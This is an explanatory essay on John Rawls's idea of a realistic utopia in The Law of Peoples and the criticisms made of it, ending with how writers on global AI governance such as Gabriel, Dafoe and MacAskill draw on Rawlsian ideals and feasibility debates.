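# Rawls's realistic utopia and the design of feasible global AI governance

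## What Rawls meant by a realistic utopia

In John Rawls's political philosophy, a realistic utopia is a just social order that does not exist but could, given human nature and workable institutions. Rawls (1921–2002) was an American philosopher in the liberal tradition who taught at Harvard for more than thirty years. He became known for *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which sets out the principles a just liberal society would follow domestically. He later treated relations between societies as a separate subject, first in a 1993 Oxford lecture and then in a short book, *The Law of Peoples* (1999). *The Law of Peoples* describes an international order of peaceful, self-governing societies and presents it as a realistic utopia.

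The phrase describes a task for political philosophers as well as a kind of society. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls gave political philosophy four roles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* summarises. Philosophers can look for grounds of agreement in a divided society, help citizens find their bearings in their own society, probe the limits of what is practicably possible in politics, and reconcile people to institutions that frustrate them by showing how those institutions came to have a rational form. The realistic utopia belongs to the third role, although reconciliation is also a recurring theme in *The Law of Peoples*.

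Rawls calls political philosophy realistically utopian when it extends what people ordinarily take to be the limits of practical political possibility. No one can infer those limits from present conditions, because people can change their institutions. Political philosophers therefore have to rely on conjecture and argue as best they can that the world they imagine might exist, "if not now then at some future time under happier circumstances".

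Rawls bases the idea of a realistic utopia on a phrase from the opening of Rousseau's *The Social Contract*, "taking men as they are and laws as they might be". He takes "men as they are" to mean people's moral and psychological nature and how it works within institutions, and "laws as they might be" to mean laws as they ought to be. He assumes that people who grow up under just institutions will come to support them, so a theorist can treat human nature as fixed without treating present conduct as fixed.

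In Rawls's realistic utopia, justice sets limits on the reasonable use of power. He does not mean a compromise between morality and power, which is how the historian E. H. Carr, who thought utopian thinking had damaged British and French policy between the wars, understood sound political opinion. Rawls rejects such a compromise because power would determine its terms.

### Ideal and nonideal theory

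Most of the book is ideal theory, the part of a theory of justice that describes just institutions under two simplifying assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are that everyone is generally willing to comply with the principles, and that conditions are favourable enough for them to do so. The first assumption excludes crime and aggressive war, and the second excludes famine and state failure.

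Nonideal theory deals with the conditions that ideal theory sets aside. Rawls divides these into regimes that refuse to comply and societies whose history, economy or culture makes a just order very hard to reach. Nonideal theory concerns the transition to a just order, and a good answer has to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work. Ideal theory comes first because reformers need at least an outline of the goal to guide them. In his view, present conditions affect how to reach that goal but do not determine what it is.

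### The conditions, for citizens and for peoples

Rawls first asks what would make a single constitutional democracy a realistic utopia and then checks whether parallel conditions could hold among peoples. He says there are seven conditions but numbers only six, because the two that make a conception of justice realistic share the first number.

One condition is that the conception of justice must take the laws of nature as they are and be stable in a way that they make possible. Rawls calls this stability for the right reasons, meaning that citizens keep to just principles out of a sense of justice acquired by growing up under just institutions. A modus vivendi, by contrast, is a truce that lasts only while each party finds it advantageous. Internationally, the same condition means taking peoples as they are when organised by reasonably just domestic institutions, and the law between them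 as it might be.

A realistic conception must also be workable. Rawls's example is primary goods, the things every citizen needs: money and property, fundamental rights and freedoms, opportunities, and the social conditions that let people respect themselves. Anyone can observe how large a citizen's share of these goods is, so citizens can be compared in practice. A measure of a people's overall utility is not workable in this sense, and neither is direct use of the economist Amartya Sen's basic capabilities, which are roughly what a person is able to do and be. Rawls considers Sen's idea important but thinks that applying it directly would take more information than a political society could gather and sensibly use. For principles that apply to peoples, he postpones showing workability until he has stated them, and says at first only that they use the familiar language of freedom and equality.

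To be utopian, a conception of justice must specify a just society using political ideals and principles, which are moral in content. In a liberal society, these principles guarantee basic rights and liberties, give them priority over the general good, and assure every citizen enough primary goods to use them. Those who propose terms of cooperation must also think it reasonable for others to accept them as free and equal citizens, not because they are dominated or manipulated. Rawls calls this the criterion of reciprocity, and it also applies to fair terms between peoples.

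The other four conditions respond to what Rawls calls the fact of reasonable pluralism, the lasting disagreement about religion, philosophy and morals that free institutions produce among reasonable people.

- All the essential elements of the conception must be political ideas, such as that of a free citizen, and none may depend on a particular creed.
- Political and social institutions must lead citizens to acquire a sense of justice as they grow up.
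- Social unity must rest on an "overlapping consensus", in which people of different creeds each find reasons of their own to endorse the same political conception.
- The conception should include a political argument for toleration. Rawls grants that this might be unnecessary where every creed in a society already teaches it.

Rawls thinks the case for toleration applies equally to peoples, who differ in creed and culture even more than citizens of one society do. But he expects moral learning to be weaker among peoples. Citizens learn to value shared institutions by living under them every day, while peoples share few institutions and are separated by distance and culture. Rawls treats this weakness as a limit on what anyone can sensibly propose as international law. He therefore asks only that each people's allegiance to the common law be sufficient, not that it be equally strong everywhere.

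### Peoples and their principles

The members of this order are peoples, a word Rawls chooses to distinguish them from states. A liberal people has a reasonably just democratic government, the "common sympathies" that John Stuart Mill thought made a nation want to live under one government, and a moral nature. This moral nature shows in its readiness to offer other peoples fair terms and to keep them, even at some cost, once assured that others will do the same. States, as theorists of international relations usually describe them, seek power, wealth and prestige. They have traditionally claimed the right to make war for their own ends and to treat their own populations as they wish. Rawls denies peoples both rights, and observes that international law has moved in the same direction since the Second World War. The distinction matters because he thinks peace between states of the traditional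 kind can only be a modus vivendi.

Rawls looks for principles for peoples by reusing the original position, a thought experiment from his earlier books. In it, parties choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing facts that would let them favour themselves. The parties first represented the citizens of one society, but in the second use they represent liberal peoples. Here they do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its strength relative to others, its natural resources or its level of economic development. They do know that conditions in their societies are good enough for constitutional democracy.

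Their choice is narrower than the domestic one. Parties who represent citizens compare rival theories of justice, utilitarianism among them. The representatives of peoples begin with a list that Rawls takes largely from traditional international law, and they argue about how to interpret it. Utilitarianism is not on the table, because no people would accept as a first principle that another people's gain could outweigh its own hardship. The parties start from equality and see no reason to leave it. The list has eight principles:

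1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples respect this.
2. Peoples keep their treaties and undertakings.
3. Peoples are equal, and each is a party to the agreements that bind it.
4. Peoples do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may fight in self-defence but may not start a war for other reasons.
6. Peoples honour human rights.
7. Peoples observe certain restrictions in the conduct of war.
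8. Peoples assist others whose unfavourable conditions prevent them from having a just or decent regime.

Rawls admits that the list is incomplete and that the duty to assist is especially controversial. Non-intervention also has exceptions, since grave violations of human rights can justify sanctions and, as a last resort, force. For that reason he keeps the class of human rights small. It includes freedom from slavery and serfdom, the means of subsistence, some liberty of conscience and the security of ethnic groups from mass murder, but not the full rights of a democratic citizen.

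### Five kinds of society

Rawls distinguishes five kinds of society. Only liberal and decent peoples, which he calls well-ordered, belong to the Society of Peoples.

| Kind of society | What marks it | How well-ordered peoples treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal peoples | A reasonably just constitutional democracy | As equal members |
| Decent peoples | Not liberal, but peaceful, respectful of basic human rights and in the habit of consulting their members | As equal members |
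| Outlaw states | Aggression abroad, or violation of human rights at home | They resist and pressure it, and in grave cases intervene |
| Burdened societies | Not aggressive, but short of the political culture, skills or resources that a well-ordered society needs | They assist it |
| Benevolent absolutisms | Respect for human rights, but no meaningful political role for members | Not a member, but with a right to defend itself |

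Decent peoples are the hard case for a liberal, and Rawls invents an example, Kazanistan, a Muslim people that reserves its highest offices for Muslims. Followers of other religions worship without fear, serve in the higher ranks of the armed forces and take part in civic life. Each person belongs to a group represented by a body in a "decent consultation hierarchy", and the government has to give dissenters a reasoned reply. Rawls repeats the original position with representatives of such peoples and argues that they would adopt the same eight principles. He thinks a liberal people should accept them as equals because contempt causes resentment, while a respected people is more likely to reform itself. He claims that something like Kazanistan is "the best we can realistically—and coherently—hope for", without claiming that it exists.

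Well-ordered peoples have a duty to assist a burdened society until it can manage its own affairs under liberal or decent institutions. The duty then ends, even if the society is still relatively poor, because Rawls believes that a country's fortunes depend mainly on its political culture and very little on its resources. He contrasts Japan, which did well with few resources, with Argentina, which struggled with many. He also cites Sen's study of four famines, in which food production fell too little to cause famine under a government that cared for all its people. On this view, money is often essential but cannot fix political institutions by itself.

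Rawls uses an example to show why he wants the cut-off. Two liberal or decent countries start with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich. Under a principle that equalised wealth between societies with no cut-off, the first would have to pay taxes to the second for as long as the gap lasted. Rawls finds that unacceptable when both peoples chose freely.

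### Cooperation without a world state

The parties in the second original position also agree on guidelines for common organisations. Rawls imagines three: a body that ensures fair trade among peoples, a cooperative bank from which a people can borrow, and a Confederation of Peoples with a role like that of the United Nations. He compares the trade body to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, and the bank to the World Bank.

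Rawls uses the veil of ignorance to argue for the trade body. No party knows whether its people's economy is large or small, so all would accept standards that keep the market free and competitive. Rawls assumes that the wealthier economies will not monopolise the market or form cartels, and that the standards can be specified, followed and enforced. If the organisations still distribute benefits unjustifiably, peoples must correct the result. Peoples have equal standing, but larger ones pay larger dues to the Confederation and put more into the bank, and they may take proportionately larger returns.

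A body like the Confederation could condemn unjust institutions inside a country, and in grave cases of human rights violations it could impose economic sanctions or even intervene militarily. Rawls would not let it offer decent members incentives to become more liberal, because he expects that to cause conflict among the members.

Rawls does not propose a world government, by which he means a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. Following Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he thinks it would either become a global despotism or rule over a fragile empire in which regions and peoples kept fighting for their freedom. But without a world government, a single strong and expansionist state is enough to restart the cycle of war and preparation for war, so peace lasts only if it is general, a point he takes from the French theorist Raymond Aron. Well-ordered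 peoples therefore need new institutions to restrain outlaw states. Liberal and decent peoples could ban nuclear weapons among themselves fairly easily, but Rawls thinks some peoples must keep some of these weapons to hold outlaw states at bay for as long as such states exist.

### The record of peace between democracies

Realist theorists of international relations hold that nothing fundamental has changed since Thucydides and that independent powers will always struggle for wealth and advantage. Rawls answers them chiefly with history, writing that firmly established liberal societies have not fought one another since 1800. He draws on the political scientists Michael Doyle and Jack Levy, and regards this absence of war as the closest thing to a simple empirical law in relations among societies.

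Rawls argues that democracies have no cause to fight each other, even if their citizens are not unusually virtuous. They can trade for the goods they lack, and they have no state religion to spread and no ruling warrior nobility that needs conquests to justify its position. Rawls calls them "satisfied peoples," a term he takes from Aron. His more specific hypothesis is that peace between democracies grows more secure the more fully each of them has certain supporting institutions: fair equality of opportunity, a decent distribution of income and wealth, government as employer of last resort, basic health care for all, and public financing of elections together with public information about policy.

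Rawls needs the more precise version of the democratic peace claim because actual democracies have a mixed record. The United States helped overturn elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, and Rawls blames monopolistic and oligarchic interests that moved the government to act without the public's knowledge. When the democratic peace fails, he expects to find a defect of this kind in a democracy's institutions.

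That expectation makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The evidence also fits the theory loosely, because most of the studies count a state as democratic if it has regular elections with opposition parties, a parliament at least as powerful as the executive, and participation by as few as a tenth of adults. Rawls's standard is much higher, so the studies mostly cover societies that fall short of the ones he describes. They don't cover decent peoples, whom he defines as peaceful. Critics dispute whether the whole order is realistic.

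Even an unbroken peace could be a modus vivendi. Rawls adds a process of moral learning to explain how it could become stable for the right reasons. When peoples see one another keep the rules over a long period, and evidently intend to, they come to trust each other. In time they accept as an ideal the rules they first accepted for their own advantage. Religious toleration developed this way. It began as a truce between hostile faiths and became a principle that the leading religions recognise. Rawls conjectures that the same process could occur among peoples, but says that history has to confirm it.

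### Reasonable hope

Like Kant, Rawls believes that a society of well-ordered peoples will one day exist, but he argues only that it could exist, somewhere and at some time. This possibility must connect with "the deep tendencies and inclinations of the social world", so logical possibility is not enough. If people have good reasons to believe such a society is possible, he thinks, that belief already protects them from resignation and cynicism and gives their political efforts a long-term goal, whether or not they live to see success.

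Rawls responds to the charge that the idea is a fantasy after Auschwitz. He accepts that something like the Holocaust could happen again, but holds that the great evils of history, including unjust war, persecution, starvation and genocide, follow from political injustice and would eventually disappear under just or at least decent institutions. He argues that abandoning hope because of these evils would let the evildoers destroy the living as well and so complete their victory. A workable conception of justice between peoples, he says, turns longing into "reasonable hope".

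Reconciliation also requires people to see the social world, with its permanent differences of creed, as reasonable. Rawls argues that people need not regret those differences if a society that has them enjoys more justice and liberty than any feasible alternative. He does not expect everyone to agree, since religious and secular fundamentalists would see his world as a nightmare of fragmentation and false doctrine. Some who accept its principles may still live in misfortune or spiritual emptiness, because a liberal order secures people's freedoms and the means to use them but leaves their spiritual lives to them.

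## Whether such an ideal can be feasible and useful

Rawls calls his order realistic because he thinks human beings, with the moral psychology they have, could live under it. Critics who call it unrealistic often mean something different, for example that no government would agree to it. The word covers four separate questions: whether people are capable of living in such an order, whether anyone can reach it from the present, whether it would last, and whether describing it helps anyone decide what to do. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. A society might be able to keep a just constitution for centuries but have no way of adopting one.

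Philosophers mostly use "feasibility" to mean whether a political order can be reached from the present. *Global democracy and feasibility*, an article about whether international institutions could be democratic, adopts a definition from the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith. On this definition, an outcome is feasible when a given agent, starting in a given context, can bring it about through a given set of actions. According to the article, critics of global democracy such as Robert Dahl, Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane rarely specify these four elements when they call it unrealistic.

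Philosophers agree that a feasible outcome needs an accessible path of actions leading to it, but they disagree about what makes a path accessible. Some ask how likely the agents are to succeed, some whether they would succeed if they tried, and some how burdensome the attempt would be. *Global democracy and feasibility* argues that the right test depends on what a principle is for and when it should take effect. A rule for this year has to work with people's present resources and aims. A principle for the distant future only has to be reachable by some series of steps, and doubt about those steps is not enough to reject it while the evidence is inconclusive. This standard suits Rawls, who claims only that a Society of Peoples could exist at some time, but it also means that almost nothing anyone could observe today would refute him.

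### Whether people are just enough

The political theorist William Galston (2016) argues in *What “realistic utopias” are — and aren’t* that political theory has to guide action, so its requirements must be possible by a standard suited to politics. Because people vary in their capacity for morality and justice, he concludes that no one should expect a reasonably just society in Rawls's sense. He also denies that people need to believe in such a society to avoid resignation and cynicism, and thinks there is a principled course between complacency and utopian aspiration.

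Two years earlier, the philosopher David Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, had defended theories of justice that people will almost certainly never live up to. His first answer to the objection that people will never do what a theory requires is that the theory does not predict that they will. He grants for the sake of argument that no one has a duty to do what they cannot do, but being unlikely to do something is different from being unable to do it. Estlund is almost certain not to dance like a chicken during a lecture, yet he could easily do it, and the dance does not get harder as it gets less likely. Moral philosophers already accept this distinction in private life, where they keep the rule against lying even though hardly anyone avoids all wrongful lies.

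Estlund also distinguishes doing something from getting others to do it. If a school requires a teenager to arrive on time, his parents may have no way to make him, but the requirement applies only to him, and he could easily meet it. Similarly, a rule against nepotism in government hiring requires all officials to refrain from it, without requiring anyone to make them refrain.

But legislators and diplomats are usually in the parents' position. They have to treat other people's likely conduct as part of their circumstances, and Estlund agrees that they need a theory for this, which he calls "concessive". He borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate, who has a duty to accept a manuscript and review it, but knows that he would not finish the review. The professor should therefore decline. He still has the duty to both accept and review the manuscript, but that gives him no reason to accept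 it without reviewing it.

Galston and Estlund therefore disagree mainly about the purpose of a theory of justice. Estlund accepts that a practical goal needs a fair chance of success, but denies that a true standard of justice has to be a practical goal. Rawls cannot rely on this defence alone, because he offers his order as a goal and as a ground for hope. He can answer Galston better with his account of how institutions form character. His order requires only that enough people acquire a sense of justice to sustain the institutions, not that everyone be equally just. Whether institutions can cultivate that sense in enough people is an empirical question, and the fact that people vary does not settle it.

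### Steps towards the ideal

Rawls requires a transitional policy to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective, and a policy can pass two of these tests but fail the third. Conquering an outlaw state to reform it might be possible and effective but could still be wrong. A treaty that every government would sign might achieve nothing. *Burdened Societies and Transitional Justice* points out that Rawls says little more than this, then builds a fuller model for societies that lack the conditions for just institutions.

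In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, A. John Simmons (2010) defends Rawls's approach by explaining what the policies are supposed to be effective at. For Simmons, nonideal theory is a theory of transition, so an effective policy brings a society closer to being able to achieve justice as a whole. Removing one injustice is not enough if it makes the remaining ones harder to remove. Reformers may have to accept a smaller improvement now to achieve a larger one later, within the limits of what is permissible. On this view, they cannot judge whether a policy is effective without some idea of the ideal they are working toward. *Justice in Theory and Practice* follows the same reading and describes Rawls's ideal as a practical good for people to pursue.

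In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen argues that reformers do not need an ideal to aim for, because they can compare two options without knowing the best one. Anyone can find out which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest of all. Similarly, people could see that abolishing slavery would make a society more just without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be like. Knowing the best option is also not enough to rank the others, since they may depart from it in different ways.

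Simmons answers Sen with another mountain analogy. Climbers who want to reach the highest peak need to know where it is, because the easiest way up from where they stand may lead to a lower one. They can use Sen's comparison to learn which of two nearby peaks is higher, but not which is on the way to the highest.

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus uses a similar image in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) but is more doubtful about pursuing the ideal. Institutions interact, so changing one can alter the value of the rest, and a local improvement can lead away from the ideal. But people know most about societies like their own and least about very different ones. Reformers who reject a nearby improvement to pursue the ideal therefore give up a fairly certain gain for one they may have misjudged. A defender of Rawls can reply that the ideal may be provisional, and that reformers can favour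 steps that keep later choices open. This is sensible, but it gives the ideal much less authority than Simmons does.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that ten states have 100 warheads each. In the ideal disarmament treaty, all ten states would join, each would keep no more than ten warheads, and inspectors would check compliance. The negotiators cannot get this treaty and have to choose between two others.

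One treaty keeps the wide membership and the strict limit but drops inspection. Six of the ten states expect the others to cheat, so they secretly keep all their warheads. The other treaty is more modest, with eight members and a limit of 40 warheads each, but it includes inspection, and all eight comply.

| Treaty | Members | Limit per member | Inspection | Warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | No | 1,000 |
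| Ideal | 10 | 10 | Yes | 100 |
| Without inspection | 10 | 10 | No | 640 |
| Modest | 8 | 40 | Yes | 520 |

The treaty without inspection has worse effects than the modest treaty, although its terms are closer to the ideal because they include two of the three features in full and the modest treaty's include only one. It leaves 120 more warheads, and four honest states with ten warheads each face six dishonest states with 100 each.

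Economists call this the problem of second best. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when a market cannot meet one of the conditions for an optimal result, meeting more of the others does not always improve the result. In Estlund's political example, a society of very impartial people might do best without certain schemes to compensate victims of injustice, because such schemes can encourage selfish thinking. But abolishing them among people as they are could be a disaster. Estlund regards this as a danger in using an ideal, not a flaw in the ideal itself. Uwe Steinhoff is harsher. In *The Uselessness of Rawls's “Ideal Theory”* (2015), he concludes that Rawls's ideal theory has no use in the real world, although other kinds do.

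The negotiators could avoid the mistake by counting warheads instead of features, but then they can rank the two treaties without mentioning the ideal, as Sen would expect.

The ideal matters more when the choice has later effects. Suppose negotiators could also choose a phased treaty with the same eight members and inspection. It limits each member to 45 warheads this year, and the limit falls by five a year until it reaches ten, when the last two states join. This treaty leaves 560 warheads now, 40 more than the modest one, but only 100 after seven years. Negotiators who compared only this year's totals would choose the modest treaty, and if it never changed, the total would stay at 520.

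Sen's supporters could answer that the negotiators should compare the totals over all the years, which still does not require a perfect treaty. That seems right, but someone had to think of ten states with ten warheads each as a goal before anyone could draft a schedule for reaching it. In this example, the ideal helps the negotiators find an option, which they then judge by its effects.

### The ideal as criticism

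The political theorist Marit Böker, in *The Concept of ‘Realistic Utopia’*, defends ideals on other grounds. She distinguishes three types of realistic utopia by what is supposed to make them realistic:

- In Type I, the theorist stays within what human beings can do. A Type I utopia could not include a society in which no one sleeps, because people need sleep. Böker puts Rawls here.
- In Type II, the theorist adds a route from the present. A sleepless society could qualify if pills to replace sleep were already under development. Her examples are George Lawson, who wants modest visions that people keep revising in the light of political events, and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who looked for workable alternatives to capitalism.
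- In Type III, the theorist can imagine anything but is realistic about utopias themselves. No vision is perfect, so no one may claim final authority for one or impose it. Many utopias compete on equal terms.

Böker prefers Type III because she thinks the main danger of utopias is authoritarianism rather than impracticality. Unlimited visions can even protect against authoritarian rule. Some of the "facts" that people take for granted in politics result from power struggles or vested interests, and people notice this more easily when they imagine a society without those "facts". A utopia can help in this way even if no one intends to build it.

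Böker therefore objects to Rawls limiting his ideal to institutions that people can "understand and act on, approve, and endorse". She argues that this limit lets present attitudes help decide what counts as possible, and that Rawls lets power influence the ideal after criticising E. H. Carr for doing the same. Rawls could reply that he treats only people's moral nature as fixed, not their present attitudes. But he offers no method for telling a permanent trait from an attitude that better institutions would change, so the reply meets only part of the objection.

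Type III has a drawback too. A utopia without limits can show that an arrangement is open to question, but the negotiators in the treaty example still need to know what the other states will do. To keep any one vision from dominating, Böker looks to deliberative democracy, in which citizens test political claims by giving one another reasons. She admits that in practice governments usually control such discussions and the participants are far from equal.

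### Objections to Rawls's own order

Allen Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argues that Rawls wrote rules for a "vanished Westphalian world" of self-contained states. Buchanan accepts that representatives of societies could choose principles for relations between states in roughly the way Rawls describes, but thinks they would choose different principles if they took account of two facts. First, the world already has a global basic structure. Rawls uses "basic structure" for the main institutions that shape people's prospects in life, and international economic institutions now do this across borders. Second, the populations of actual states are not peoples in Rawls's sense, with common sympathies and a shared government. Representatives who knew this would want principles for distributing wealth internationally and for handling conflicts between groups within a state, which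 Rawls does not provide.

Rawls has a partial answer on the economy. He proposes rules for trade and common organisations, and he accepts that inequality is unjust when it has unjust effects on relations between peoples. He can therefore recognise a global structure without requiring equal wealth. But he does not say how large an effect has to be before it is unjust, or who decides. On divided populations, he says he begins with the simple case in the hope of working out principles for harder ones. This order is reasonable, but it leaves little guidance for a state whose groups are already fighting.

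In *Probing the Limits of Rawls's Realistic Utopia*, Annette Förster (2016) questions Rawls's assumptions about compliance. Even in his nonideal theory, Rawls assumes that liberal and decent peoples comply with his principles, and he attributes problems to outlaw states and burdened societies. He also treats societies as largely closed and self-sufficient. Förster argues that he therefore overlooks the injustice and conflict that arise when liberal and decent societies breach the principles or when interdependent societies harm one another. She concludes that Rawls only partly shows that his order is practicable, but she still finds his principles useful as policy guidelines.

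A Rawlsian can say that assuming compliance is a deliberate simplification, because theorists need to know what the rules should be before they can say what counts as breaking them. Rawls also knew that democracies misbehave, and he blamed defects in their domestic institutions. This explains why members break the rules, but a people harmed by a breach also needs to know how it may respond, and Rawls says much less about that.

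Lavender McKittrick-Sweitzer (2019), in *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy*, argues that these gaps could turn the Society of Peoples into a modus vivendi, the kind of truce Rawls wanted to avoid. The decline could start with unequal power. For example, an imaginary country called Haplessburg joins an international arrangement to obtain natural resources it lacks, and comes to depend on the other members so much that it has to stay even on bad terms. Peoples also can't be sure that others will keep their treaties, because Rawls does not say what happens when one breaks them. Those that keep the rules may suffer for it, and a people that fears for its survival will put security before its values.

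McKittrick-Sweitzer adds the case of an "aggressive state", which respects human rights but threatens to invade a neighbour unless the neighbour hands over its resources without payment. Rawls writes that respect for human rights is enough to rule out forceful intervention, including sanctions. On McKittrick-Sweitzer's reading, the neighbour and its allies must therefore wait until the state attacks.

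This case is weaker than it looks. Rawls classes any state willing to go to war for its own interests as an outlaw state, whatever it does at home, and he lets well-ordered peoples deny such states aid and exclude them from cooperation. The neighbour therefore has some recourse before an invasion, although Rawls's remarks on sanctions suggest otherwise and he never reconciles the two positions.

The general argument also moves too quickly from the possibility of decay to instability, since any order could decay. For Rawls, an institution is stable if departures from justice are "effectively corrected or held within tolerable bounds by forces within the system". His best answer is that moral learning among peoples is such a force. But peoples can learn to trust one another only if they can tell who is keeping the rules, and the treaty example shows what may happen when they cannot. His answer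 is therefore much stronger if the Society of Peoples has reliable means of checking compliance, which Rawls does not describe.

McKittrick-Sweitzer proposes two changes. The first would allow peoples and states to respond with sanctions, or in grave cases with force, when another imposes an unjust inequality on them. The second would let reasonable citizens of every country, including those outside the Society of Peoples, join the public discussion that shapes its rules. The first change would give weaker peoples some protection, but powerful ones could use a loosely defined injustice as a pretext for intervention. Wider discussion might restrain them, although it would not by itself stop a powerful state.

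Some philosophers would be less troubled by a modus vivendi. Fabian Wendt uses the term for institutions that people accept as second best, that let them live together in peace despite deep disagreement, and that meet minimal moral standards. Such an order would fall short of Rawls's ideal but could be a large improvement on war.

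## How writers on AI governance use the idea

Few writers on AI appear to use the phrase "realistic utopia" or draw on *The Law of Peoples*. Those who cite Rawls mostly use the original position or the principles he wrote for a single society. Sahebi and Formosa (2025) observe more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, that writers on AI and justice often discuss justice within one country, and that those who discuss global justice do not always build on a philosophical theory of it. Sahebi and Formosa consider Rawls's primary goods but prefer Sen's and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, because people in different circumstances turn the same resources into different levels of well-being.

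### Gabriel and *The Law of Peoples*

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) which values designers should build into AI systems when people disagree about values. He cites the pages of *The Law of Peoples* where Rawls introduces the realistic utopia, but for a different idea, the fact of reasonable pluralism. He argues that even someone who had found the true morality could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so designers who built it into a powerful technology would be imposing it. He also cites the book for the idea that a non-liberal society may have its own overlapping consensus.

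Gabriel argues that aligning each AI system with the principles of the society that uses it is not enough, because some societies accept oppressive practices, groups with decent but different moralities still come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide along national lines as the internet. He looks instead for a global overlapping consensus, and considers human rights the best-known candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all defended them on their own grounds.

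Gabriel's version is more demanding than Rawls's. The common ground he describes may include health care and education, while Rawls keeps his list of human rights short because grave violations can justify intervention. Gabriel also considers what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and suggests they might consider AI aligned only if it benefits the world's worst-off people. The representatives of peoples in Rawls's second original position, by contrast, accept only the duty of assistance, with its cut-off.

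Gabriel thinks it may be premature to speak of a global consensus on AI. He cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents in which Anna Jobin and colleagues found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. Gabriel adds, following Rawls, that people must continue to endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. This is close to stability for the right reasons, although Gabriel applies it to principles for AI systems rather than to an order of peoples.

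### Rawls's domestic theory

Two years later, *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel 2022) applied Rawls's theory of domestic justice to AI. Rawls's principles cover a society's basic structure, and Gabriel argues that AI now helps run parts of it, including parole, welfare and credit. These systems deeply affect people's prospects and influence whether many separate choices add up to a fair distribution over time. For example, a credit score can raise the price of a loan, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

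Gabriel draws several requirements from this:

- Those who deploy such systems owe citizens a public justification, and developers should test the systems and explain their performance in ordinary language.
- The systems must respect basic liberties, which may now include protection from invasive surveillance and manipulation.
- They must support fair equality of opportunity, which can mean correcting for existing social disadvantages as well as removing bias from the software.
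- Any inequalities they produce must benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible.

A government could use this list to judge a welfare algorithm, but not to decide what it owes other governments or how governments should jointly control a dangerous system. Someone who accepts Buchanan's claim that a global basic structure already exists might extend Gabriel's argument across borders, but Rawls declined to apply his domestic principles of distribution internationally.

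Morten Bay (2023), in *Participation, Prediction, and Publicity*, argues that a proposal to have an AI system carry out the deliberation that produces a social contract for humans misapplies Rawls, because human participation is essential to his theory. This objection is relevant to *Justice After Identity* (2026), which suggests that a language model could, in principle, behave more like Rawls's imagined chooser than a human respondent does, because it has no fixed material position in society. Even if that is true, the model's answer is only a prediction about a fair choice. Citizens still have to examine the principles and accept them for their own reasons, because the institutions' stability depends on that consensus.

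### AI ideal governance

*AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda that the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote at Oxford, divides the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance. AI ideal governance, Dafoe's name for a line of thought close to Rawls's realistic utopia, is the study of what institutions and norms for AI should look like in the future. A researcher who studies private AI laboratories might ordinarily begin with their present incentives and regulation, but in ideal governance would ask what a laboratory committed to safety would write into its constitution.

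In his "ideal theory", Rawls assumes full compliance and favourable conditions. Someone working on AI ideal governance need not assume either, despite the similar name. For example, choosing officials by lot could count as an ideal arrangement, even though people recommend it partly because politicians have faults. Much of this work could be nonideal theory in Rawls's terms.

Sceptics object that AI ideal governance is dangerous because a single blueprint may leave no room for people who want different lives, and because an attractive goal can lead its supporters to excuse harm done in pursuing it. The philosopher Karl Popper made the second objection to utopian politics in general. Defenders reply that a plan for institutions need not prescribe how individuals live, and that people can change the goal when they find a better one. The first reply is close to Rawls's view, since he also limits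 his ideal to political institutions. The second depends on who has the power to change the goal, since a government that has already built the institutions may not want to change them.

Others think such ideals are demotivating because they can make the present look hopeless or strike people as strange. They also think the threat of extinction may move more people to act. Defenders answer that different people respond to different appeals, which is plausible but supports only a modest role for ideals. Rawls expects more from his, because he thinks a reasonable belief that a just world is possible protects people from cynicism.

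Critics also complain that ideals do not guide action, because no one can predict how AI will develop. Defenders reply that some choices depend on the goal. People who want AI to take over only dull work have reason to develop systems that assist human workers, while people who want it to take over all work have more reason to plan a universal basic income. This example shows how a goal can affect policy, but not whether the policy would succeed, so Rawls's three tests for a transitional policy would still apply.

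In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, Cave (2026) argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough. Cave proposes a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope, informed by the turmoil of the twentieth century.

### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an intermediate goal for society in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He defines viatopia as a stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares humanity to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but can see that they should move to higher ground.

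MacAskill rejects utopianism because earlier generations were confident about perfect societies that now look terrible. He also rejects "protopianism", the writer Kevin Kelly's name for solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Popper had called piecemeal engineering. A transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) would bring many large problems at once, so people would need a larger aim to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to improve security.

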